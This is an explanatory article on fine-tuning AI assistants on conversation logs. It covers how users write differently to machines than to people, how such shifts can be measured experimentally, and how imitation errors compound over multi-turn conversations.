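# Training an AI assistant on recorded conversations when users treat it differently from the people it copies

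## How assistants learn from recorded conversations, and where the copy can fail

Most current AI assistants run on a language model, a statistical model that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers often teach the model how to reply by training it to reproduce one side of recorded conversations. The demonstrator is whoever gave the replies on that side, such as a nurse on a clinic's chat line, a paid writer, or an earlier model. After training, the assistant takes the demonstrator's place, and users may treat it differently. They may write less, or leave out things they would have told a nurse. The assistant then has to reply in situations that its training examples never contained.

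A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an assistant is trained on and those it meets in use. In conversation, it has two causes: the assistant's own replies and a change in the users. A developer who corrects for one may not correct for the other.

### What the logs contain

A conversation log is a stored record of a conversation between a user and a demonstrator or assistant. It contains at least the text of each turn, in order, and identifies its author. The public corpus in *WildChat* (2024) contains one million conversations between users and ChatGPT, with over 2.5 million turns in total. For each conversation, it also includes timestamps, the user's state and country, a hashed IP address and some browser details. Users consented to the recording in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), most of these conversations consist of a single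 exchange, so the corpus provides less evidence about how longer conversations develop than its size suggests.

Companies typically develop and evaluate assistants on old chats between customers and human agents, according to *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025). Where no such chats exist, developers can pay people to write them. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains about 10,000 written dialogues in which crowd workers played both roles. In *Taskmaster-1* (2019), 7,708 of the dialogues were each written by one worker, so the user's lines are that worker's guess at what a user would type.

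Recorded conversations can also come from Wizard of Oz studies, in which users believe they are talking to a program while a hidden person, the wizard, writes its replies. In *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg justified the method by explaining that speakers adapt to what they take the other party to be, as adults do with children or foreigners. Transcripts of people talking to people are therefore an unreliable guide to how they will address a computer. For *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan had 30 professional programmers each work for about 90 minutes with a "virtual assistant" that human experts operated.

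Wizard logs have their own weaknesses. Eberhart and colleagues do not expect a copy of the wizards to be optimal, because wizards cannot search a large body of documentation quickly and each follows their own strategy. *Taskmaster-1* points out that users notice quite soon that the other side understands them as a person would, and then stop simplifying their language. Users in a wizard-style dataset may even know from the start that they are writing to a human, as they did in *Frames* (2017). What users believed is worth recording if the logs will be used to train a replacement, because the transcript alone may not show it.

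Logs from an earlier model, such as those in *WildChat*, come closest to the intended use because the users knew they were talking to a machine. But they were responding to that machine's particular habits and faults. Dahlbäck and colleagues made the same objection to logs from the systems of their day, arguing that users adapt to the system they are using, which limits what developers can learn from its logs about the next one.

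### From a log to a trained assistant

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a language model to predict given replies. Suppose a nurse on a clinic's chat line sends three replies in one conversation: two questions, then her advice. The log yields three training examples, one for each reply. In each example, the input is the history, meaning everything said in the conversation before that reply, and the target is the nurse's reply.

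The model reads the history and assigns a probability to every token that could come first in the reply. The training program looks up the probability of the nurse's first token. It then appends that token to the input, whatever the model itself would have chosen, and moves on to her second. For a reply of n tokens y₁ … yₙ after the history h, the loss, in the form that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives for training web-browsing agents, is

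loss = −(1/n) × [log π(y₁ | h) + log π(y₂ | h, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | h, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where π stands for the model's probabilities. If a three-token reply gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 0.34; a model certain of every token would have a loss of 0. The program changes the model's parameters slightly so as to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole set of logs.

Developers compute the loss only on the demonstrator's tokens, using a mask that excludes the user's messages from the loss but leaves them in the input. The forum post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* calls a missing mask the most common mistake its author sees in empirical alignment research. Without the mask, the model also learns to write what users write. The post describes a customer-service model that made a sexual remark during a demonstration to a potential customer in 2021. Its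 developer eventually found that a user had once written the remark to the model. It is less clear how often this does harm in deployed products. One commenter doubted that training on both sides is generally a mistake, since related side tasks often improve a model, and the author agreed that he would be mildly surprised if it often caused odd effects in ordinary commercial use. The evidence for harm is anecdotal, but adding a mask takes almost no effort.

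To judge the result, developers keep some logs out of training and compute the same loss on them. It helps to split the logs by user, so that one person's habits don't appear in both sets. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which trained models to imitate users, split *WildChat* this way, using scrambled network addresses to tell users apart, with 89% for training, 5% for validation and 6% for testing. A low loss on the held-out logs means that the model predicts the demonstrator well in conversations it has not seen.

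### What prediction error leaves out

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply, given the conversation so far. The nurse has an implicit policy, and the fine-tuned model is another. Training a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's choices is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner predicts those choices from fixed records. Supervised fine-tuning on conversation logs is behavioural cloning in which each choice is a whole reply.

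Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat fine-tuning formally as imitation learning, for one question and one answer. Suppose the demonstrator always answers as well as possible and her policy is one of N candidates among which the learner chooses. After m examples, the learner that minimises the loss falls short of her average score by at most 6 log(2N/δ)/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. With enough examples, this gap can be made as small as desired. The guarantee applies only to new questions from the same source as the training questions, and it requires a manageable list of candidate policies.

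When that list is too rich, minimising the loss can fail even with a demonstrator who is never wrong. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under a strict marking scheme only 0 is correct, and under a lenient one both are. The strict scheme is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0. Her answers fit the lenient scheme equally well, so a learner that has adopted the lenient scheme may answer 1 to every question it has not seen without increasing its training loss. The example proves that a learner can fit the records perfectly and still fail on new questions. It does not predict that real language models will do so, since their earlier training disposes them towards some rules over others.

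Conversation adds another difficulty because the next question depends on the last answer. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish static evaluation, in which a model responds to fixed histories, from interactive tasks, in which its reply affects what the user writes next. Testing on held-out logs is static. When a developer scores the assistant's third reply, the history contains the nurse's first two replies and the patient's answers to them, and the log has no patient answers to anything the assistant wrote.

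### A clinic example

In a hypothetical clinic, a nurse advises patients by chat. Good advice needs eight facts: the patient's age, the main symptom, when it began, how bad it is, the temperature, existing illnesses, medicines and allergies. Patients who write to the nurse give the first six in their opening message. She asks about medicines, then about allergies, and then gives advice based on all eight facts. The clinic trains an assistant on her logs, and it reproduces her side of those conversations without error.

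Patients write shorter messages to the assistant than to the nurse. Their opening message gives four facts and leaves out when the symptom began and which illnesses they already have. The assistant asks about medicines, then about allergies, and then advises, because the nurse always advised at that point. It has only six of the eight facts, so its advice is worse, but a supervisor who reads its replies one at a time will find that each resembles the nurse's.

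The rules "ask two questions, then advise" and "ask until you have eight facts, then advise" produce the same replies in every one of the nurse's logged conversations, so they have the same loss on both the training and the held-out logs. They differ only when the opening message contains fewer than six facts, which never happens in these logs. Real logs are less uniform. If a few patients had told the nurse only four facts, and she had then asked four questions, the second rule would have fit the logs better and the model could have learned it.

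### Two ways for conversations to change

Conversation histories depend on the policy of whoever is replying and on how users respond. Replacing the nurse with an assistant can change both. Policy-induced shift is the part of the distribution shift that occurs because the assistant replies differently from the demonstrator, which leads to different histories. User-response shift is the part that occurs because users respond differently to the same words when those words come from the assistant.

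The clinic's trouble is entirely user-response shift. The assistant asked the nurse's questions in the nurse's order, and the two facts went missing before it had written a word; the patients were answering the same invitation to describe their problem, from a different partner. For policy-induced shift, change the story. Let the assistant phrase its question about allergies so vaguely that patients skip it, as they would have done had the nurse phrased it that way. The numbers of facts available at the time of advice, all of them invented, would then be:

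| | Patients believe a nurse is writing | Patients know an assistant is writing |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's two questions | 8 | 6 |
| The same, with a vague question about allergies | 7 | 5 |

Moving from the left column to the right shows user-response shift, and moving from the upper row to the lower shows policy-induced shift. In practice the two may not simply add, because a change in the users can cause a change in the assistant. An unusually short opening message, for example, gives the assistant a history for which it has few examples, making it more likely to reply in ways the nurse never would.

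Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, define policy-induced shift in the same way, as the gap between the histories in fixed logs and those that arise when the new policy talks to users. If users follow the same response rule as before, small differences between the old and new policies on logged histories put an upper limit on the total damage, although that limit grows with the square of the number of turns. The clinic's patients do not meet that condition. Wang and colleagues use a separate error term for a change in the users, which compares two kinds of user while the assistant's policy stays fixed. They compare simulated users with real ones, but the same comparison can also be used for patients facing a nurse and patients facing an assistant.

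Copying the nurse more closely would fix the vague question but not the short opening messages, because the copy was already perfect there.

The evidence on whether users tell assistants less than they tell people is mixed. Zhang and Yu found that customers wrote less politely and less grammatically to a chatbot than to human agents, but they found no significant difference in how informative the messages were. Their data come from customer service. The next section describes an experiment on symptom reports, which is closer to a clinical setting. A wizard study can isolate the change in users' behavior, because the same hidden person can write the replies whether users are told they are talking to a person or a computer. Dahlbäck and colleagues built one of their collections this way, with some participants who knew that a person was answering and others who believed it was a computer.

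### Fine-tuning beside reinforcement learning

In 2026 supervised fine-tuning is often the shorter first stage of training an assistant. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a large model with openly available weights. Reflection trained two specialists from the same starting model, one for reasoning and tool use and one for behaviour towards users, and later merged them. Each first went through a short phase of supervised fine-tuning to set the format of replies and tool calls and to introduce desired behaviour. Each then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. For the reasoning specialist, this second stage ran for four weeks and produced over 100 million attempts.

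Most of the demonstrators in this recipe are models. Reflection took many of its examples from earlier versions of its own model, and had people write some of the examples that teach the assistant its identity. For open-ended conversation, it took real opening prompts from *WildChat* and continued them for up to 32 turns with a user simulator (a program, now usually a language model, that plays the user in training or testing). Such multi-turn conversations made up 15% of the second specialist's examples and about a quarter of its tokens. The user messages after the first are therefore the simulator's predictions of how people would have responded to the new assistant.

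Supervised fine-tuning on logs is static-context training, meaning the model learns replies to recorded histories it did not help produce. Reinforcement learning can also be static if it starts every attempt from a fixed log. On-policy training uses conversations the current assistant took part in, so the assistant is exposed to the consequences of its own replies.

The first stage still matters to the second because, as Reflection found, reinforcement learning can dramatically change how often a behaviour occurs, but the behaviour has to occur before training can reward it. In Reflection's approximate mathematical model, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in a share p of attempts change at a rate proportional to g × p(1 − p), where g measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives. When p = 0, this rate is zero. Reflection's language model at first rarely declined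 to answer questions beyond its knowledge, so the developers added fine-tuning examples, two thirds of them refusals to guess, before they rewarded such refusals. The clinic's assistant is in a similar position. It has copied a nurse who never needed to ask a third question, and if it almost never asks one, reinforcement learning has very little to reward.

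## Measuring how users change when the demonstrator is replaced

User-response shift starts with users' beliefs about who will read their words. An experimenter can vary only that belief and compare what people write, so a developer can measure part of the shift before training an assistant.

### Writing for a machine

Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports about two common complaints, unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. They led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a physician would read the reports. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), the reports for the supposed chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently a patient needs care. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for the supposed physician.

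The participants wrote their reports before receiving any reply, so the difference comes from the users alone. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, so it was not limited to people describing an imaginary illness. Its size is harder to judge, because the University of Würzburg calls the loss of suitability measurable without giving a figure and does not report how much the reports varied in length. A consultation also continues after the first report, and a nurse or an AI assistant can ask for whatever is missing.

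Customers can react to a much smaller change than a new reader for their messages. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding a single sentence at a telecommunications company. In a chat window on the company's website, "Lisa, an automated chatbot" greeted customers. The chatbot answered a message itself if its software recognised the request with confidence above 0.95. Otherwise an employee stepped in without the customer's knowledge.

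For two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of this service. About half of the customers saw an extra sentence in the welcome message, about a human colleague who would read and answer any message that the chatbot could not. Independently of this, about half received a notice whenever an employee stepped in. The average numbers of words per customer message were:

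| | No notice when an employee steps in | Notice when an employee steps in |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence about a human colleague | 7.12 | 7.21 |
| Sentence about a human colleague | 8.75 | 8.90 |

The welcome sentence lengthened messages by 23%, or about 0.29 standard deviations. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread around their average, was between 5 and 6 words. An effect of this size is modest for one customer but easy to detect across thousands. The notice barely changed the averages, which cover the whole chat, including messages from before the notice. Also, 38.5% of the customers who were due to see a notice never needed an employee.

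Employees might have written differently when customers knew about them, which would have changed the customers' replies. The researchers found no systematic difference in the employees' behaviour. They also ran an online experiment without employees, in which 288 paid participants asked a chatbot about an unexpectedly high phone bill. The chatbot gave everyone the same prepared answers and paused once for 50 seconds, as if an employee were typing. Participants' messages averaged 7.11 words with no mention of a human, 9.02 with the welcome sentence, 10.61 with the notice and 12.26 with both. Since everyone received the same replies, the difference came from what the participants believed.

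All of these customers knew that a chatbot was answering them. The experiment measured how the possibility of a human reading their messages affected their behavior, so replacing a human agent altogether could change it more.

### Shorter messages and missing facts

A longer message does not necessarily contain more information. In an example from Gnewuch and colleagues, a customer who thinks only a chatbot is reading types "wrong bill", while one who expects a human writes a greeting, a full sentence about the monthly bill and a request for help. The extra words add courtesy and grammar, but the company learns almost nothing new from them.

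The field data are consistent with this. Function words, such as "the" and "and", made up 35.0% of the average message without the welcome sentence and 39.9% with it. Multiplying these shares by the average message lengths gives about 2.5 and 3.5 function words per message, so function words account for roughly one of the 1.6 added words.

The chatbot recognised fewer messages when customers wrote longer ones, so the company's employees had to send 1.03 messages per chat instead of 0.74, and their time per chat rose from 38 to 53 seconds. The researchers estimate that this extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38–70%. They acknowledge that the effect on workload may fade as the technology improves, and current language models handle full sentences well, but the change in how customers write does not depend on how well the chatbot understands them.

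Zhang and Yu's customer-service comparison separates style from content. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, scored each customer message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. They scored 0.5% lower on informativeness, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.535).

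Zhang and Yu do not report assigning customers at random. If the company sent different kinds of request to its human agents, the comparison mixes the effect of the partner with the effect of the request. The 1-to-5 score is also coarse, so a message with five of the six facts it should contain could easily receive the same score as a complete one. Outsiders cannot count the facts themselves because privacy rules keep the data closed.

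Research on convergence, people's tendency to adopt the words of whoever they are talking to, also provides evidence for similar behaviour. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that people do this at similar rates with language models and with other people, in eight languages. A 2021 study found a difference, which the newer paper attributes to the incoherent replies of earlier bots. However, convergence is separate from disclosure, since a patient can adopt the assistant's word "fever" and still leave out their temperature.

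The same paper found that language models adopt their users' wording more strongly than people do. A change in how users write can therefore affect how the assistant writes, even if the developer has not changed the model.

For the clinic, the number of needed facts matters, and message length is a poor substitute for it. The developer can list the eight facts in advance and have someone mark which ones each conversation contains. The person marking should not know what the patient believed about the reader.

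### Why people tell a machine less, or more

Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the longer messages to impression management, people's concern with how they appear to others. Participants in the online experiment rated this concern from 1 to 7 after the chat. The average was 2.74 without any mention of a human and 3.66 with the welcome sentence. In the researchers' statistical model, the concern accounts for a little over a third of the sentence's effect on writing style.

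They call this full mediation, meaning that the concern explains the whole effect, because the part it leaves unexplained is not statistically significant. But that part is more than half of the effect, and a sample of 288 may be too small to detect it. Another weakness is that people answered the questions after writing their messages, so those who had just written carefully may have concluded from this that they cared about the impression they made.

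Kunde and Reis propose other reasons for the short symptom reports. Many people assume that an AI system matches them to standard patterns and misses what is particular about their case, which psychologists call uniqueness neglect. Patients may also doubt the system's ability to diagnose, or worry about privacy. The University of Würzburg presents these as likely explanations, so addressing any one of them may not restore the missing information.

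A 2014 experiment led by Gale Lucas at the University of Southern California found the opposite effect. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* reports that her team recruited 239 adults for a session modelled on a clinic's intake appointment. A computer-generated character conducted the interview. People disclosed more, and reported less fear of disclosing, when the researchers told them they were speaking only to a computer, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*. Lucas and her colleagues attribute this to the sense that "no one is observing or judging". USC Today adds that people were more honest about their symptoms, however embarrassing.

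The same motive could explain these findings. Lucas and Gnewuch both varied whether people believed there was an unseen human behind a machine. People who care about the impression they make on that human may write politely and in full sentences, and may also avoid mentioning how much they drink. If they believe no human is there, they no longer have that reason to do either.

The tasks also differed. An interviewer led the conversation in Lucas's sessions, whereas Reis's participants decided for themselves what to write. People can save effort by leaving out details nobody asked for, but they have to dodge a direct question to withhold the answer. They may therefore tell a machine less when they must volunteer details and doubt that it will use them, and more when it asks and they would fear a person's judgement. This is a conjecture from a few experiments on different tasks. A single experiment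 could test it by varying the supposed reader, the sensitivity of the facts and whether anyone asks for them.

The interviewer's design may also affect how much people disclose. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues expect virtual humans to encourage disclosure when designers make them supportive and "safe" to talk to. An assistant that seems to store everything for a company's staff to read may lose this advantage.

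People can also share personal details more readily with a machine that seems more human. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, studied a clothing retailer's chatbot that bought used clothes from customers. The chatbot asked about the clothes, made a cash offer, and then requested an address, a legal name and a phone number. The researchers gave each of 323 customers a random selection from three human-like features: jokes, delays that imitated typing, and a package they called social presence, which combined a human name, casual language and signals that someone was reading and typing.

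Only 2.3% of customers gave a phone number to the chatbot without these features, and the share was 13.6 percentage points higher with all three. The baseline is very uncertain because 2.3% would be one person in a group of about 43. Customers who disliked the offer also had no reason to give their number, so the figures reflect both willingness to disclose and willingness to sell. In a second experiment with 546 customers, social presence alone raised the share who completed the process by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.046), which supports the effect on sales.

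The human-like features also made customers more sensitive to the size of the offer, which varied at random around $3.50 per item. Without the features, a higher offer had no detectable effect on completion. With all three, each additional dollar per item raised the completion rate by about 15 points. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people suspect a human buyer of opportunism and examine the offer more closely. If this holds elsewhere, customers will haggle more in logs of human buyers than they would with an assistant, and an assistant trained on those logs may raise its offer when customers would have accepted the first one.

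A symptom interview may work differently from a sale. Schanke and colleagues warn that human-like features in a medical chatbot could lead patients to present themselves in a better light. In the clinic, patients might tell an assistant less about when a symptom began and more about tablets they have stopped taking. These changes could cancel out in a total across the eight facts, so the developer should record each fact separately.

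### Asking for what users leave out

A short opening message does little harm if the assistant asks for the rest. Language models can do well with complete information. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the three language models tested recognised nearly every medical situation when they received the complete information directly. Reis's team recommends programming medical assistants to request missing details and showing users examples of good descriptions.

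Logs from 2025 and earlier suggest that models seldom asked for clarification. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied grounding, which is how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. They had GPT-4o-mini label every turn in samples from *WildChat*, Bing Chat and *MultiWOZ*. In the conversations with language models, the models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs.

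According to the paper's summary, models initiated clarification three times less often than humans, but those humans were the models' users, who have a different role in the conversation. For copying a demonstrator, the relevant comparison is with human assistants. The crowd workers who played the assistant in *MultiWOZ* also clarified in 2% of their turns, though this comparison is loose because the datasets contain different tasks. Still, a low rate of clarification doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to copy its demonstrator.

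Models and human assistants differed more clearly in other behaviour. Models gave users more than they had asked for in 45% of turns, against 5% for the crowd workers. Corrections and restated requests made up 23% of users' turns with models and 7% with the crowd workers. Some users gave up on correcting the model and started a new conversation. In *WildChat*, 10.7% of sessions began with a correction or restatement of a request from the previous half hour, which a count of corrections within conversations would miss.

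Users were more likely to correct or restate something directly after a message that had done so than at the start of a conversation. The probability rose from 0.12 to 0.30 in *WildChat* and from 0.08 to 0.32 in Bing Chat. Successful exchanges also tended to follow one another.

The *WildChat* figures do not prove that one failure causes the next, although Shaikh and colleagues describe this pattern as compounding. Suppose that a fifth of users correct the model in 41% of their messages, perhaps because their tasks are hard, that everyone else does so in a little under 5%, and that no message affects the next. The overall correction rate would be 12%. The rate directly after a correction would be about 30%, because most users who have just corrected the model belong to the first group. This invented population matches the *WildChat* figures without any compounding. To find out whether failures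 cause more failures, a developer would have to change an early reply at random and follow what happens.

The researchers also built a test from 1,740 opening requests in *WildChat*. When a request called for a question, models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 asked an appropriate one only 2.22% of the time. They seemed capable of asking, though. When a separate program predicted that the user would need help and added an instruction to ask, a small Llama model's overall accuracy rose to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so a developer should measure the rate again on the model that users will face and compare it with the rate in the demonstrator's logs.

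### Varying the label and the replies separately

Most experiments vary only who answers, only what users believe about who answers, or both at once. Reis's team varied only who users thought was reading. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a study that randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI agents that interviewed them about their symptoms. None of the agents was human, so differences between the groups would reflect the agents' behaviour. To add social presence, Schanke and colleagues replaced the words "automated service bot" with a human name and made the language more casual at the same time, so customers may have reacted to either change.

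A two-by-two test separates the two changes. The developer randomly assigns each user to one of four groups, which differ in who answers (the demonstrator or the assistant) and in who the user thinks is answering. In the clinic, the average number of facts available at the time of advice might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Patients think a nurse is answering | Patients think an assistant is answering |
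|---|---|---|
| The nurse answers | 8 | 7.5 |
| The assistant answers | 7.5 | 5.5 |

When patients are told they are talking to an AI assistant rather than a nurse, they share on average half a fact less if the nurse is actually answering and two facts less if the assistant is. Replacing the nurse with the assistant reduces what patients share by half a fact if they still believe they are talking to her, and by two facts if they don't.

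In this example, the nurse notices short opening messages and asks another question. The assistant handles messages written for a nurse but not the shorter ones that patients write to a machine. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of changing the label depends on who responds. Averaged over the table, changing the label and changing the responder each lower the number of facts by 1.25. A developer who reported only those averages would miss that most of the loss occurs when both change together.

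The label's effect on a patient's opening message is purely user-response shift, because nobody has replied yet. Later in the conversation, the label's effect also includes the responder's reaction to what the patient left out. To measure only the change in patients' behavior at that stage, the developer can have the nurse send every patient the same list of questions and compare the answers to each question across labels.

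Small details can reveal who is responding or add an unintended message. A nurse could not write a 200-word reply in one second, so the assistant's replies need a realistic delay. The two welcome messages should match in length and tone, apart from the words that identify the responder. Gnewuch and colleagues worried that their own sentence hinted at the chatbot's limits, because it mentioned questions the chatbot could not answer. They tested a neutral wording on a further sample, in an experiment with 410 people, and found no significant difference in how people wrote.

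The developer should also ask users at the end who they think was answering. If patients recognise the assistant by its style, the group told that a nurse is answering will include many who don't believe it, and the measured effect of the label will be too small. In their online experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues measured this belief on a scale from 1 (an automated chatbot) to 7 (a human employee). The averages were between 2.24 and 3.27 in all four versions, so most participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, as the researchers intended.

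The results should also include patients who leave after reading the welcome message. If people who are impatient with machines leave, those who remain may write long messages, and the label will appear harmless. The developer can measure the share who leave in each group and, in a second analysis, count them as having supplied zero facts. The developer should also keep returning patients in the same group, or analyze only their first conversation, as Schanke and colleagues did with returning customers in their experiment.

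Two of the four groups involve deception. A developer should not deceive patients with real symptoms about who is advising them, and California requires companies to disclose a chatbot's identity. The developer can instead recruit volunteers, give them written cases to present, and explain the deception afterwards. But volunteers may care less about the advice than patients do, and a written case lists the facts for them.

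Researchers can also run a version that doesn't deceive patients. Every patient learns that an assistant will answer. A nurse also reads the conversations of a random half, who learn this from the welcome message. This measures the effect of a human reader, but it may understate the effect of removing the human responder altogether.

The developer can leave out the most objectionable group, in which the assistant poses as a nurse. The total change is a drop from 8 facts, with a nurse whom patients recognise as a nurse, to 5.5, with an assistant whom they recognise as an assistant. The other three groups are enough to split this drop into a loss of 0.5 when the label changes and a further loss of 2 when the responder changes. However, the developer cannot estimate the interaction between label and responder without all four groups.

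### How many users the test needs

The required number of users depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let d be that difference in standard deviations. A test at the 5% level has 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, if each of the two compared groups contains about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

users. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.25, n is about 251. An effect the size of the one that the welcome sentence had on message length, 0.29, would need just under 190 users per group. If Reis's 500 participants were evenly divided between the two supposed readers, the experiment had enough people to detect a difference of about 0.25 but would often have missed a smaller one.

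If the number of facts per patient has a standard deviation of 2, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations is half a fact. A study with only 16 patients in each group would detect a loss of two facts.

The two-by-two test uses patients efficiently because each one counts in two comparisons. With 126 patients in each of the four groups, 252 see each label and 252 meet each responder. About 500 patients are therefore enough to detect an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations from either the label or the responder.

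Detecting the interaction takes many more patients. It is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half of the patients, so its variance is four times that of an average effect. Detecting an interaction of 0.25 standard deviations takes about 500 patients in each of the four groups, or 2,000 altogether. In the clinic example, the interaction is 1.5 facts, or 0.75 standard deviations, so about 56 patients per group would be enough.

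Individual facts need their own sample-size calculation. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of opening messages that give the temperature, the developer needs about 290 patients per label. If the developer tests all eight facts this way, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%, assuming the label has no effect and the facts are independent. Dividing the 5% significance level by eight keeps that chance below 5% but raises the number of patients needed to about 470 per label.

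A clinic with too few patients for the full test can start with only the patients' opening messages. Patients write these before anyone answers, so only the label can affect them, and the developer can pool all patients who saw the same label, regardless of who answered.

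## Estimating how small differences grow over a conversation

A developer can use held-out logs to measure how often the assistant's next reply would differ from the demonstrator's, but only on recorded histories. In use, one different reply changes the history for all later replies, so a low error rate per turn can still affect a large share of a long conversation. The size of the effect depends on whether the conversation can recover and whether users respond to the assistant as they did to the demonstrator.

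### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the performance gap between a copied policy and the original can grow with the square of the number of steps in a task. They tested their methods on two video games, but the argument also applies to a conversation of H turns, where a turn is a user's message and the reply to it.

Suppose the nurse from the clinic example always gives the same reply to the same history, and the penalty for a bad turn is at most 1. For a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0 to H − 1, let pᵢ be the probability that the copy would reply differently from the nurse at turn i, given a history from the nurse's own conversations.

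Now imagine the nurse and the copy talking to two identical patients, who respond to the same words in the same way. The two conversations match word for word until the copy first gives a different reply. The probability that this happens at turn i is at most pᵢ. Counting turn i itself, H − i turns then remain, and each can cost the copy at most 1 more than it costs the nurse. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

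sum over i from 0 to H − 1 of (H − i) × pᵢ

Each weight in this sum is at most H, and the probabilities add up to H × p, where p is their average, so the extra cost is at most H²p. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the same bound in different notation. In the notation used here, it is J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + H²p, where J is a policy's expected total cost.

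The timing of the errors matters as well as their number. If every turn has the same error rate, the sum is p × H(H + 1)/2, about half of H²p. It reaches the full H²p only if the errors come at the very start. In an example by Ross and Bagnell, J(copy) is (1 − pH) × J(demonstrator) + H²p. This happens if the copy goes wrong on its first turn with probability pH, does as badly as possible from then on, and otherwise matches the demonstrator. With an average error rate of 2% and 40 turns, it would go wrong at the start of 80% of conversations and could lose, on average, 32 turns out of 40. The average error rate can hide a weak first reply, so a developer should calculate the disagreement rate separately for each turn of the held-out logs.

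Quadratic growth also occurs in simpler settings. Ross and colleagues give a 2006 formula from Kääriäinen for a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program has an error rate of p during training, it makes about H/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2p)^(H+1)]/(4p) mistakes over H items when it has to build on its own predictions. The formula fits a string of zeros and ones in which one wrong symbol makes every later symbol wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 2%, this gives 0.98 mistakes in 10 symbols and 10.3 in 40.

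### The recurrence for dialogue

Wang and colleagues proved a version for dialogue that keeps the weights H − i and lets the demonstrator vary her replies. It uses the following quantities:

- π is the assistant's policy and π′ is the demonstrator's.
- The reward is a score for one reply, given its history. It lies between −R_max and R_max.
- J(π) is the expected total reward over H turns. Higher is now better.
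- εᵢ is the deviation at turn i, meaning the distance between the two policies' probabilities for the next reply, averaged over the histories that the demonstrator reaches at that turn.
- Δᵢ is the distance between the distribution of histories that the assistant reaches at turn i and the distribution that the demonstrator reaches.

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible outcomes. If the nurse always asks about medicines and the copy does so with probability 0.98, the distance is 0.02 for that question plus 0.02 for everything else, or 0.04, which is twice the probability that the copy replies differently.

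All conversations start in the same way, so Δ₀ = 0. By turn t, the assistant and the demonstrator may have reached different histories, which contributes Δₜ. They may also reply differently to the same history, which contributes εₜ. The distributions of history and reply together therefore differ by at most Δₜ + εₜ. Then the user responds. Wang and colleagues assume that users follow the same response rule with both policies, and applying one rule to two distributions cannot move them further apart. This gives the recurrence

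Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ

Starting from zero, Δₜ is at most ε₀ + ε₁ + … + εₜ₋₁. The expected reward at turn t differs by at most R_max × (Δₜ + εₜ), so a deviation at turn 0 can reduce the reward at all H turns, a deviation at turn 1 can reduce it at H − 1 turns, and so on. Adding up the turns gives the theorem:

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R_max × the sum over i from 0 to H − 1 of (H − i) × εᵢ

If the deviation is ε at every turn, the right-hand side is R_max × ε × H(H + 1)/2. Rewards may be negative, so the reward for one turn can fall from R_max to −R_max, a drop of 2R_max. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the bound can be halved, which cancels the factor of two in the distance.

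The theorem gives an upper limit on losses, and losses in real conversations may be much smaller. The paper's experiments used simulated users and training conversations of at most seven rounds, which is too few to show how losses grow over 40 turns.

### What a 2% error rate does

If an assistant has a 2% chance per turn of leaving the recorded histories and cannot return, the probability that it is still inside them after n replies is 0.98 to the power n. Adding up the probability of being outside at each turn gives an expected 1.04 turns outside in a 10-turn conversation and 12.8 in a 40-turn one. Multiplying the 2% rate by the number of turns would give 0.2 and 0.8, which is right only if every departure lasts a single turn.

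The other extreme assumption, that conversations never return, is also unrealistic. Suppose that half of the strayed conversations return at each turn. If q is the share of conversations outside at one turn, the share at the next turn is 0.5q + 0.02(1 − q). This share settles at 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%, so the expected number of turns outside grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. Over 40 turns, the expected number is about 1.5.

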